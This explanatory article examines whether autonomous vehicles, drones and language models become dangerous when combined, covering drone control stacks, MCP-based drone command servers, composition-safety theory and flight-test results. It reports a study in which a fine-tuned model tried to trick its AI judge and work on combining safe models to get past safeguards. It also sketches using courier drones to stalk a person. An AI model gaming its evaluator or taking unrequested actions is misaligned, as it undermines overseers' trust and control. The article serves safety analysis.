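# Combining autonomous vehicles, drones and language models into dangerous systems

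## Three abilities and the claim that they combine dangerously

Autonomous vehicles drive themselves on roads, drones fly with no pilot on board, and large language models answer questions and write code in response to requests in ordinary language. Different companies make them for different customers. A concern in AI safety and security policy is that the three could act together through cloud services and do serious harm, even if each is harmless or useful alone.

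Composition means joining separate abilities so that the output of one directs or informs another. For example, a language model can read a map and send a drone to a place on it. The vehicles, drones, models and services that act together in this way form a composite system. Its orchestrator is the model or program that turns a goal into tasks and assigns them to machines.

### What each part does

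The driving stack is the software that drives a car. According to *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), it has to work out what is around the car, what is likely to happen next and what the car should do. Perception software turns raw sensor data into a simpler description of the scene, such as a box around each object or a grid of occupied space. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go. Planning software then computes a path the car can follow, and actuators carry it out through the throttle, brakes and steering. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this modular design and an alternative, end-to-end driving, in which a single system does the work of all the modules.

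*Autonomous Driving with Deep Learning* (2020) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to change lane or give way) and motion planning (the exact path through traffic). An outside program that only set destinations would affect the route, and the car would handle everything else.

A drone's counterpart to the driving stack is the autopilot, which keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands such as flying to a point. PX4 and ArduPilot are the two dominant open-source autopilots, and millions of vehicles fly on them. A command to fly somewhere sets off a cascade of controllers, which PX4's *Controller Diagrams* lay out for aircraft with several rotors. The outermost controller compares the drone's position with its target and commands a velocity in proportion to the gap:

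velocity = gain × (target position − present position), up to a fixed maximum.

The next controller compares that velocity with the actual one and commands an acceleration, which the software converts into an amount of thrust and an angle of tilt. One controller then turns the error in tilt into a rate of rotation, and another corrects the error in that rate. Finally, the mixer translates the result into a command for each motor. Nothing in the cascade represents why the drone should go to a given point.

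A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word of a text. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* lists abilities that result from this training, including holding long conversations, writing working code from plain instructions and scoring high marks in university examinations, all with varying reliability. The model outputs only text, but that text can affect the world through a tool call, which is a structured request for an outside program to do something.

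Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, explain how a server offers drone functions to language models. An ordinary program, the host, connects the model to the server. At the start of a session, the host fetches a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. It includes that list in every request to the model. The model replies with text and, when it needs a tool, the tool's name and the values to fill in. The model can only request tool calls; the host runs them, sends back the results and repeats the cycle until the model declares the mission complete.

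Two open standards make it easy to connect language models to drones. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a program describe its tools once for any language model. MAVLink is the standard messaging language of most open-source drones. Without shared standards, connecting ten models to ten drone platforms would take a hundred bridges, one for each pairing, instead of about twenty adapters.

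### Layers of control

These programs work at very different speeds, and the differences largely settle which of them can do which job.

A drone stays stable by making corrections every few milliseconds, and it could tumble if it missed them for even a short while. In the PX4 autopilot, most motion-sensor drivers take a thousand readings a second, and the innermost control loops of such autopilots run on the aircraft at hundreds of cycles a second.

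Steering around obstacles and along a path takes fractions of a second. The simulated drone in *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) has a fast layer that picks out lines, gates and obstacles in the camera image and sets the drone's velocity 30 to 50 times a second. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, runs beside it and only gives advice. In a follow-up, *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), the model takes several seconds to answer, so the drone slows down while it waits. It also records its positions so that it can go back if it has flown into the area of interest in the meantime. A drone that kept flying at ten metres a second would travel thirty metres while waiting three seconds for an answer, and the fast layer would make about a hundred decisions without the model's advice.

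Language models suit mission planning because it happens over seconds or minutes, so a delay of a few seconds in deciding which field to survey next does no harm. People also describe missions in words ("check the north fence, then come back"), unlike motor speeds. And a plan leaves time for something else to check it. In *PEACE* (2026), a drone system on this pattern, the language model writes a mission plan in a single pass, and a separate service validates every motion command before the drone moves. Its designers chose this over a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions and outputs movements directly. They gave up that model's quick reactions to get plans that a person can read and audit.

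Even at the slow layer, models have trouble with timing. Ramos Silva and Burke had to add a tool that only waits and monitors. Without it, a model would order the take-off and then immediately order the onward flight, and the drone would fly into the ground before it had gained height.

The layering matters to the argument about danger because an orchestrator needs no skill at flying or driving. The machine supplies that skill, and the orchestrator only has to send commands the machine already accepts. The aircraft also does not depend on the orchestrator to stay in the air. If the link fails, the autopilot can circle on the spot or return to its launch point.

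### From swarms to joined abilities

The concern is older than tool-calling models. In February 2017 a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the findings a year later. The report covered only deliberate misuse of technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

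Two ideas from Brundage and colleagues bear on composite systems. The first is that autonomous machines could let one person launch many drones at once. Most robots at the time had a human pilot, so the number of willing pilots limited the number of machines in an attack. Software could also choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, which no human team could realistically do. The second idea is that if one AI system on a central server runs many robots, a single successful attack on that server could make all of them fail together. The worst case they imagined was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, causing friendly fire or the targeting of civilians.

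Neither idea requires combining different abilities. A swarm multiplies one ability, and the report's fictional example of a physical attack involves a single cleaning robot that slips in among identical machines at a ministry. In the report, language generation is mainly a way to write phishing messages and fake news. The press also presented the dangers separately. For example, DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) listed automated hacking, driverless car crashes and weaponised commercial drones.

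Brundage and colleagues also gave reasons for doubt that still hold. Groups such as ISIS and Hamas had already attacked with drones under human control, so the threat did not depend on AI. An attacker also needs a dangerous payload, and developed countries generally restrict explosive materials with reasonable success. Drones could also be controlled through registration rules, no-fly zones in their software, and a single manufacturer, DJI, which held about 70% of consumer sales. However, they noted that physical defences are expensive and protect airports and military bases but few of the places where people gather. They expected attack to stay ahead of defence for some time.

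The idea that combining systems might itself be dangerous came later. In 2023 the UK government suggested, in a paper on the future of the most capable AI, that more general systems might come from combining narrow ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, developed this idea. It catalogues the risks that appear when AI systems interact, including emergent agency, which covers abilities and goals that a group has but none of its members has.

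They argue that a narrow system is safe partly because of its limits. It may work in only one domain, not plan far ahead or keep no long-term memory. Combining it with a system that lacks that limit may remove the protection. In their chemistry example, separate programs can plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise compounds. Joined in a loop of testing and revision, they could design dangerous new compounds, which is far beyond what any of them does alone. They see a parallel in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), where a short-sighted component that acts and a passive component that evaluates can together plan for the long term.

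A drone's autopilot only follows the commands it receives, a self-driving car goes to whatever destination someone enters, and a language model cannot move anything. Each of these limits acts as a kind of safety feature, and combining the systems could remove all of them at once.

Hammond and colleagues do not claim to have seen these three abilities combine dangerously. They call the discussion of emergence among advanced agents "necessarily quite speculative", and say in a footnote that they know of no case in which such agents showed collective agency, or in which collective agency posed an obvious risk. They do cite preliminary evidence of a related danger, that different abilities can be combined to get round safeguards, but the experiment split hacking tasks between two language models and involved no physical machines. Since then, the defence company Scout AI has demonstrated a system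 that joins ground vehicles, drones and language models.

Their most practical complaint is that developers test AI systems in isolation, so models that each pass as safe could still cause harm in combination, either inadvertently or because a malicious actor combines them. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant suspected that interactions among millions of agents could be how people lose control of AI systems altogether. Another thought that proper controls on deployed systems could deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks.

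### The argument in five premises

The concern about combining autonomous vehicles, drones and language models consists of five claims. Each is named below, followed by the main doubt about it.

1. *Connection.* A language model or similar orchestrator can direct vehicles and drones with technology that exists today. When a model supervised a long drone mission for Ramos Silva and Burke, however, six of nine scored trials failed, and *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) still treats the control of several drones by one human pilot as an open research question.

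2. *Reach.* Cloud access lets one orchestrator command machines in many places, and it gives them the use of larger models than they could carry. The same link is a weakness, since it can drop, an opponent can jam it and the company at the other end can close the account.

3. *New harm.* The composite system can do harm that its parts, used separately, could not. Human pilots already carry out drone attacks, so it may be that most of the harm comes from the drone and very little from the joining.

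4. *Wider access.* People who could not have built such a system before now can. Software does nothing to supply the dangerous payload, which may be the harder thing to get.

5. *Missed by checks.* Tests and safeguards on each part fail to detect the danger of the whole. Yet some safeguards work without any knowledge of the plan: a geofence is a boundary, enforced by software, that a machine may not cross, and no aircraft left its permitted zone in 110 trials in which Ramos Silva and Burke tested one.

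The argument fails if the premise of connection or of new harm is false, because there is then either no composite system or no reason to fear it more than its parts. The other premises affect the size and likelihood of the danger. Someone could reject wider access entirely and still worry about what states and well-funded groups might build. Evidence for one premise also tends to be little help in judging the others. For example, a demonstration by a company with a large engineering staff supports connection but doesn't show whether an amateur could repeat it.

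### Three routes to harm

Much also depends on how the harm comes about. A hostile user may build a composite system to hurt people, or break into someone else's. Brundage and colleagues considered only this route. All five premises bear on it, and a safeguard helps only to the extent that it withstands deliberate attempts to remove it.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. Hammond and colleagues describe a case from the 2003 Iraq war in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. In a composite system, such a mistake can begin in more places. A model may misread a camera image, and the orchestrator may turn the error into an order, which the autopilot will then carry out precisely. Wider access hardly matters here, since even an experienced,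 fully licensed company can have accidents. Such a company will also want its safeguards to work.

The remaining route is an AI agent that, as orchestrator, does something its operator never asked for. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues further trained a Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how hidden commands can manipulate language models. They then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to trick the judge in 4% of cases when it had been led to expect another language model as the judge, and never when it expected a human. The documents had supplied the idea and the task was trivial, so the result is weak evidence about drones or vehicles, but it does show a model using a method that nobody had requested. Ramos Silva and Burke allow for that possibility by treating the language model as an untrusted commander. Their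 server checks each command before it reaches the aircraft, requires confirmation of critical commands and can reject any of them.

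## When harmless parts make a dangerous whole

Almost any machine can do things that its parts cannot. A car can drive, for example, though its engine and wheels cannot on their own, and nobody finds that alarming. The premise that combining harmless parts can create new harm therefore needs an exact meaning before anyone can test it.

Let R(X) be the set of outcomes that certain people can bring about with X in a certain time. Joining two parts, A and B, adds something new when

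R(A joined to B) is larger than R(A) ∪ R(B).

The union sign ∪ pools two sets, so the right-hand side contains everything those people could do with A alone or with B alone. Any extra outcomes on the left exist only because the output of one part now directs or informs the other. The composition is dangerous if those extra outcomes include a serious harm.

Measuring what a connection between machines adds requires comparing what the same few people can do in the same time with and without it, because people can also pass information between machines by hand. Someone who reads an address off a screen and types it into a drone's controller has connected the two, though slowly. A large enough crowd with binoculars and telephones could do most of what any surveillance system does.

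*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest possible example. It has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, which is that an agent with both u1 and u2 also gains f. An agent with only u1 or only u2 can never use the rule, so each is safe alone, but together they reach f. This happens because the rule needs two capabilities. If every rule needed just one, one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could, so two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

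Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. Every dangerous combination therefore contains at least one minimal unsafe set, a combination that becomes safe if any one member is removed. This suggests testing a combination by removing each part in turn and checking whether the harm is still possible. If it is, that part was not contributing.

The proof shows that some pairs of individually safe parts are dangerous together, but it does not show how many. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on his methods, concedes that the mathematics is not new. Security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine minor privileges into major ones. Spera offers some evidence that capabilities often require several others at once. Among 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several software tools, 42.6% involved such a capability. None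 of the tasks involved vehicles or drones, though, and most such requirements are harmless. In his example, a travel assistant needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight.

### A van, camera drones and a dispatcher

A courier firm might use a self-driving delivery van, a few camera drones that look for safe places to leave parcels, and a language model, the orchestrator, that dispatches them all. Normally the system delivers parcels. Given a different goal, it could follow a person across a city all day. The drones would spot the person, the van would carry the drones between districts, and the orchestrator would use each sighting to decide where to send the van and drones next.

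The example passes the test because no part could do the job alone and each one is necessary. Without the dispatcher, somebody has to watch the video and direct every machine, which one person might manage for an hour but hardly for a day. Without the van, the drones must stay near their launch point, because a small drone's battery rarely lasts an hour. Without the drones, the van can see only what is visible from the road, so it loses anyone who walks into a park.

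The van and the dispatcher matter only because the outcome is following someone all day, across a city. One drone and its pilot can follow someone for ten minutes without them. Claims about dangerous composite systems are often vague about the outcome. To be testable, a claim has to specify the harm, how long it lasts and how many people it takes to run the system.

Several other dangers resemble composition and fail the test.

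| Case | What produces the harm | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, flown by hand, films a neighbour's garden | The pilot and a single machine | Ordinary misuse |
| A language model finds software flaws, for attackers as well as defenders | One part, with nothing joined to it | Dual use |
| Fifty identical drones close an airport for a day | More copies of one part | Scale |
| A larger model plans an attack that its predecessor could not | A change inside one part | New ability from training |
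| The van, drones and dispatcher follow a person all day | The connections between unchanged parts | Composition |

Scale is the hardest of these to separate from composition. Fifty drones can do things that no single drone can, so a swarm satisfies the inequality above. The test is whether more copies of one part would do the job with the same people in charge. More drones would help to close an airport, but fifty vans with no drones would still lose track of the person in the park. Spera's model leaves out scale because a set has no duplicates, so two agents with the same capability together have only that capability. It therefore cannot represent the swarms that worried Brundage and colleagues.

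In theory, one can distinguish new abilities that come from training from those that come from combining parts by keeping the parts fixed and changing only the connections. In practice, this is harder because the two tend to appear together. A better model may make an old connection reliable enough to use.

The parts can be the same kind of machine. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that two language models, one from 2023 and one from 2024, succeeded at a harmful coding task 43% of the time when combined, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Another model graded the results.

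### Why safety does not add up

Safety engineers reached a similar view long before anyone connected a language model to a drone. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is its best-known advocate. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her work, quotes her principle: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". She told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of problems in the design and in how the components interact.

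In *Safety-III*, Leveson uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. Firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is just as reliable but not at all safe. Unlike reliability, which is a property of the gun, safety depends on where the gun is and who is nearby.

The courier's system could likewise use the same drives and flights to search for a lost child or to pursue someone who has fled a violent partner. This is awkward for Spera's approach, which begins with a list of forbidden capabilities. "Find a person in a city" would have to be on the list for the pursuit but not for the search.

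Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that all work correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated. They count many of the worst recent disasters as system failures or mixtures of the two, including Three Mile Island, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket. They write that such failures often begin when engineers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around the machine.

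Testing a whole system takes far too long to establish how likely rare accidents are. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. It would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, which is roughly what regulators expect for catastrophic failures of airliners. Aircraft makers therefore study the design closely enough to be confident that it has few faults, and then test it. A system that a user puts together from separate products may have no maker who understands the whole design, and perhaps nobody who tests it before its first use.

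A mistake spreads further when the parts of a system depend tightly on one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble in one part quickly reaches the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that these features make systems prone to accidents, but find it too pessimistic to call accidents inevitable. They point to air traffic control, whose designers deliberately kept the parts apart. Controllers work in separate sectors with few, carefully limited handovers, and aircraft fly far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

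A single dispatcher for a van and several drones removes that slack, because one misread address can send every machine to the wrong place. The firm could restore some of it, for instance by making the drones wait for a separate confirmation before they leave a district. So combining systems makes such accidents more likely but not inevitable.

### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Engineers build large systems from parts that different teams have checked separately. One method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part is guaranteed to do G if its surroundings satisfy assumption A. The whole is sound if the other parts and the outside world satisfy every part's assumptions. For example, a car's brakes might guarantee a stop within forty metres if the road is dry, but that guarantee does not apply on ice, even if the brakes are working properly.

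For the courier firm, the guarantees might look like this:

- The van reaches its destination without hitting anyone, assuming that somebody with a legitimate errand chose the destination.
- The drones take steady pictures from inside their permitted zone, assuming that the firm has a right to film what is there.
- The dispatcher produces an efficient plan, assuming that the goal is to deliver parcels.

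When someone uses the system to follow a person, all three guarantees still hold. The van obeys the traffic rules, the drones stay inside their geofence and the plan is efficient. Only the assumptions fail, and they are all about purpose, which no sensor on the van or the drones can measure.

Assumptions cause trouble even when everyone means well. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the assumptions engineers make about a system's environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort. The classic case is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked well on the smaller Ariane 4. The software did what it was specified to do, but its designers had assumed a lower sideways speed than the new rocket reached.

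Spera argues that his result differs from assume-guarantee reasoning because no component breaks a guarantee, and two correct components together produce something new. The difference may be smaller than he suggests, because one could give the first agent the assumption "no partner of this agent has u2", which the dangerous pairing would violate. But somebody would have to think of such an assumption in advance for every dangerous partner, including products that do not exist yet.

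Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no list of approved products can be exact. They imagine senders and receivers, each with a number. A sender only transmits its number to its partner. A receiver runs a dangerous program if its own number arrives, and otherwise does nothing. Each is harmless alone, and a pair is dangerous only if the numbers match.

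Suppose a regulator wants a list that includes both agents in a pair if and only if they are safe together. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both go on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they go on it too. The list now includes both sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

This result is weaker than it may seem. A regulator could get a perfectly safe list by banning every receiver, though this would also forbid many harmless pairs. The receiver also contains the dangerous program from the start, so an inspector who read its code might well reject it. The courier's drones contain no such program, so they are harder to object to than the agents in the proof.

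Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so developers could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse, such as email filters, belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

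An order to a drone is often like that email. "Go to the corner and keep the camera on the man in the blue coat" could help a courier find a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They say it applies less strongly to accidents and has exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also don't think testing models is useless.

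Cullen (2024) argues in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The courier example gives this view some support. A model can write one email with almost no information about the scheme behind it, but a dispatcher needs much of the plan to assign the tasks, so it has a better chance of detecting that something is wrong, even if it cannot tell the lost child from the person in hiding.

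### The arithmetic of long chains

So far we have treated an outcome as either achievable or not. But real machines sometimes fail, and a system that needs all its parts to work fails more often than any one of them.

Suppose a mission has five stages that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p. If the stages are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, the mission succeeds with probability p⁵.

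- At 90% per stage, the mission succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).
- At 99% per stage, it succeeds 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

A mission with ten stages that each work 90% of the time would succeed only 35% of the time. For a five-stage mission to succeed 90% of the time, each stage has to work about 98% of the time. These figures are calculations, and actual missions can do worse, as the long drone mission did in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials.

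Every added part can fail, which limits what can be gained by combining parts. This is also why modest improvements in the parts can matter so much. Raising the success rate of each stage from 90% to 99% cuts the failure rate of the whole mission from 41% to 5%.

Repeated attempts weaken the limit. If each attempt has a 59% chance of success, three independent attempts all fail about 7% of the time (0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41), so at least one succeeds 93% of the time. Repeating only the failed stage takes less work. One retry raises a stage's success rate from 90% to 99%, and that of five such stages in sequence from 59% to 95%, provided that the system detects the failure and can undo it. For example, a drone can retake a blurred picture but can't retry after a crash.

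These numbers have different implications for misuse and for accidents. Unreliable parts offer some protection against misuse, although an attacker may need only one success and may not care about the failures. In ordinary operation, such as a courier firm that needs nearly every trip to go well, unreliable parts cause the accidents.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but often they aren't. Within a chain, dependence can make the mission more likely to succeed. If the same fog causes every failure, the five stages succeed or fail together, and the mission succeeds 90% of the time instead of 59%. If no two stages ever fail on the same mission, it succeeds only 50% of the time.

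Repeated attempts help less when a shared cause can make them all fail. Suppose that fog or a network outage ruins every attempt on 30% of days, and that each attempt succeeds 84% of the time on the other days. A single attempt then succeeds about 59% of the time on average. With three attempts on the same day, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 70%, compared with about 93% if the attempts were independent.

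Composite systems have many shared causes of failure. If a dispatcher has the wrong address, all its drones receive it, and a model that misreads an image once will probably misread it again. An attacker's first failure may also warn the target or lead the service provider to close the attacker's account.

Backups have the same problem. Ariane 5 carried a second guidance unit, but it ran the same software and failed in the same way. A backup can even cause the accident. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

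### Is the danger really in the payload or the intent?

Someone could accept the definition and the arithmetic and still argue that the danger comes from the bomb a drone carries, or from what a stalker wants to do, rather than from combining the parts. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about biological weapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the cells and spreading the result.

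For attacks that need a payload, the objection is largely right. Removing the explosive from an armed drone removes most of the harm, whereas a human pilot can still carry out the attack without a language model, as ISIS and Hamas showed. Combining these systems might let the attacker reach further or manage more drones at once, but the explosive would still matter most.

Following a person requires no payload. The harm lies in knowing where someone goes and whom they meet, and the system collects that information with legal, unmodified machines. Examples include stalking, tracking journalists, and watching who attends a clinic or a protest. The case for new harm is strongest for these uses, where the difficult part is gathering information over a long period.

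Deliberate misuse requires both intent and means. The useful comparison is between what a person with the same intent can do before and after the machines are connected. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of difference marginal risk, meaning the added risk compared with what existing tools already allow.

By that standard, the courier's system may add little for a stalker with one victim. He can follow her on foot, hire an investigator or hide a tracker in her bag, all of which are cheaper than a van and several drones. The system adds more when there are many people to follow, because human labour then becomes the main cost, or when the stalker would otherwise need help. An investigator may ask what the job is for, refuse it or go to the police, and a composite system could make such helpers unnecessary. It is hard to say how often their doubts prevent harm today, so this part of the argument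 is plausible but has less evidence behind it.

Accidents can happen without a payload or bad intent. The dispatcher could misread a drone's picture of a closed street and send a delivery van down it, and the van is heavy enough to kill someone.

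## How a language model commands a drone, and how well

Researchers have tested whether language models can command drones, both in simulators and on real aircraft, and the results depend heavily on the task. Most leading models can get a drone to take off, fly to a point and land almost every time, but most failed when they had to supervise a survey lasting more than ten minutes.

### One bridge for every pair

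Until recently, most projects that connected a language model to a drone built their own interface. It typically contained a prompt written for one model, code to extract commands from the model's text, and code to send them to one kind of aircraft. Anyone who changed the model or the drone had to rewrite part of the interface.

Ramos Silva and Burke examined 22 earlier systems and found that twelve worked with only one model unless someone changed the code or the prompts. Eight could run several models, but each relied on software that no other project used. One used an open standard and flew only in simulation. The description of the remaining system did not name its model.

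Ramos Silva and Burke's program, DroneServer, removes this work by using MCP to connect to the model and MAVLink to connect to the drone. Switching to another company's model requires only a thin adapter and no changes to the drone code.

DroneServer offers 98 tools, which cover 223 of the 238 functions in MavSDK, a software library for MAVLink. The other 15 are duplicates, superseded versions or functions that the library's server never implemented. Many tools combine several functions to limit the length of the tool list, which accompanies every request and already takes up about 22,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. For example, six tools cover the 36 camera functions. Much of the set is untested in flight. In simulation, 61 of the tools ran against a real autopilot program, and the models chose 58 of them during scored flights.

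The standards do not cover everything. A function that makes a drone follow its operator works on PX4 but does nothing on ArduPilot, and the server has to allow for this and other differences between the two. DJI, which dominated consumer sales when Brundage and colleagues wrote, uses its own interface instead of MAVLink, so its drones would need a separate adapter.

### From a sentence to a survey

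In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, an operator asks in plain English for a survey of the ground around the launch point. The drone should fly back and forth through sixteen points at a height of 30 metres, pause a few seconds at each, then come home and land. With DroneServer, such a request can go through these stages:

1. The host sends the operator's words to the model, together with the list of tools.
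2. The model works out the sixteen points and replies with a tool call that asks for a mission through them.
3. The server checks the whole route against its limits. If any point lies outside the permitted zone, it refuses and gives the reason.
4. If the route passes, the server uploads it to the autopilot and returns a mission number to the model in under a second, so the model does not have to wait for the flight to end.
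5. The autopilot flies from point to point while the server records its progress. The model can ask how far the drone has got, and can pause or cancel the mission.
6. After the landing, the model reads the final status and tells the operator how the survey went.

Once the autopilot has the route, the model only monitors the flight and does not revise the plan. If the battery falls to 25%, the server sends the drone home without input from the model. The flight would continue even if the server crashed, because the autopilot holds the plan.

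A model can also control a drone more directly, by ordering one leg of the flight at a time and checking that the drone has arrived before ordering the next. This lets it respond to what happens along the way, but the mission goes wrong if the model skips a check.

### Five levels of control

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* sorts systems into levels by how much of the work the model does. A human safety pilot remains on duty up to Level 4.

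| Level | What the model produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parser | The start, the end and the places to visit, taken from the pilot's words | A list of what to look for |
| 2. Route planner | The places in order | Facts about each place, such as fuel prices, and a sense of the pilot's preferences |
| 3. Path planner | Every point along the way, with its altitude | Knowledge of airspace and aviation rules |
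| 4. Executor | The complete flight, including take-off and landing patterns | Knowledge of what each type of aircraft can do |
| 5. Autopilot | All decisions from instruction to landing, with no pilot on duty | All of the above, plus data on air traffic control |

The paper demonstrates a Level 1 system. A pilot asks it to check all forests within five kilometres of a university and mentions that five drones are available. The model extracts the place, the target, the radius and the number of drones, and ordinary algorithms do the planning. The weakness is that the model passes on only the kinds of information on its list, so the route stays the same even if the pilot adds that a delivery contains urgent medicine.

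Even at Level 5, the model would use other programs to access maps, air traffic data and flight controls, much as current models make tool calls. It would not move the aircraft's control surfaces directly. The designers stopped at Level 1 because they judged general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) not good enough to do more in safety-critical flights.

Ramos Silva and Burke place their own system at Level 4, since its models send flight commands to a real aircraft while a safety pilot watches. The jump from Level 1 to Level 4 is not clear evidence of rapid progress, because the two projects involved very different aircraft. The Level 1 system plans flights for a fixed-wing aircraft that weighs up to 510 kilograms, takes off from runways and has to fit in with airport traffic. Ramos Silva and Burke flew small quadcopters (drones with four rotors) inside a net. The levels also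 measure how much of the job the model does, not how well it does it.

### Over a thousand simulated flights

In the main experiment, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew a simulated drone. xAI's Grok 4.20 appears twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. Each model attempted each task five times on ArduPilot and five times on PX4. Including some smaller experiments, Ramos Silva and Burke collected over 1,000 simulated flights. Their test program gave the model one fixed request and issued no flight commands itself. The program determined success from flight records, not from the model's own account.

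Six of the tasks were ordinary ones:

- take off, hover and land
- fly to a point 60 metres away
- fly a square
- upload a planned mission to the autopilot and run it
- come home with the autopilot's return function
- change one of the autopilot's settings and change it back, which involves no flying

On ArduPilot, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of their trials on these tasks, and the weakest completed 76%. On PX4, seven models completed at least 90%, and the weakest completed 60%.

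The autopilots differed most clearly on uploaded missions. Five models succeeded every time on ArduPilot. On PX4, three succeeded every time and another three failed every time. This was partly because a fault in the server made it report missions as finished when they were not. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed the fault and repeated the affected flights, but in some of them the drone still climbed but never moved away from its launch point.

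Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt with so few trials. Ramos Silva and Burke use the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of which true success rates are compatible with a result. For n successes in n trials, the lower end of the interval at 95% confidence is

n / (n + 3.84).

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a true success rate of 57%, and thirty out of thirty with 89%. A model that never failed any of the six tasks might still fail about one flight in nine, which is good enough for a demonstration but not for a delivery company.

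A simple script with no language model completed all eight tasks that Ramos Silva and Burke could run it on. For a flight planned in advance, a language model mainly lets people give instructions in plain language, and it makes the flight somewhat less reliable. It becomes more useful when the task needs information that isn't in the program. In a separate test, the models had to find the nearest hospital through Google Maps, fly there and return, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. The host put the map and drone tools in one list, and the model used the answer from the map service to direct the drone, so nobody had to write special code to connect the two.

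This is composition in the strict sense, and it took almost no engineering once both services supported MCP. This composability also makes the connection premise hard to dismiss, because once someone adds a service to the list for one purpose, the model can use it for others.

A model's size still affects how well it commands a drone. Ramos Silva and Burke also ran four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a laptop. The two that finished the set of tasks could take off, hover and land, and stayed inside the permitted zone, but they failed the other six tasks. Those models had between four and eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training.

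### Keeping time

The hovering task asked each model to hold the drone steady for about ten seconds. The hover lasted between eight and twelve seconds in only 26 of 110 simulated flights, and times ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke still count all 110 as successes, because the scoring covered the altitude and the landing but not the time.

The cause is simple. The models had no clock, and almost the only way for them to let time pass was to make another tool call. The length of a hover was therefore roughly

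number of status checks × time per check.

The drone hovered too long when a model checked often and replied slowly, and too briefly when a model skipped the checks. In nine of the flights, a model wrote that it would wait ten seconds and ended the wait in the same message, so no time could pass.

On real aircraft, instructions to wait at least a certain time worked in all five flights when they included telling the model to keep checking until the time was up. Both instructions that set a deadline failed. A model needed about two seconds to decide and act on the ArduPilot drone and nearly five on the PX4 drone, so it could not meet a tighter limit. Tasks that depend on exact timing, such as two machines arriving somewhere together, would have to rely on other software.

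The largest group of failures also came from models that did not wait. In 20 trials, a model ordered a movement, received the reply "success" and sent the next command while the drone was still moving. The reply meant only that the autopilot had accepted the order.

### Losing track of a long mission

Six of the nine scored trials of the long survey failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute these failures largely to where the system kept the mission's state. The record of where the flight began, which legs remained and what counted as finished existed only in the text of the model's conversation. The server tracked only one leg at a time, but its tools sent messages that read like reports on the whole mission, and the models acted on them.

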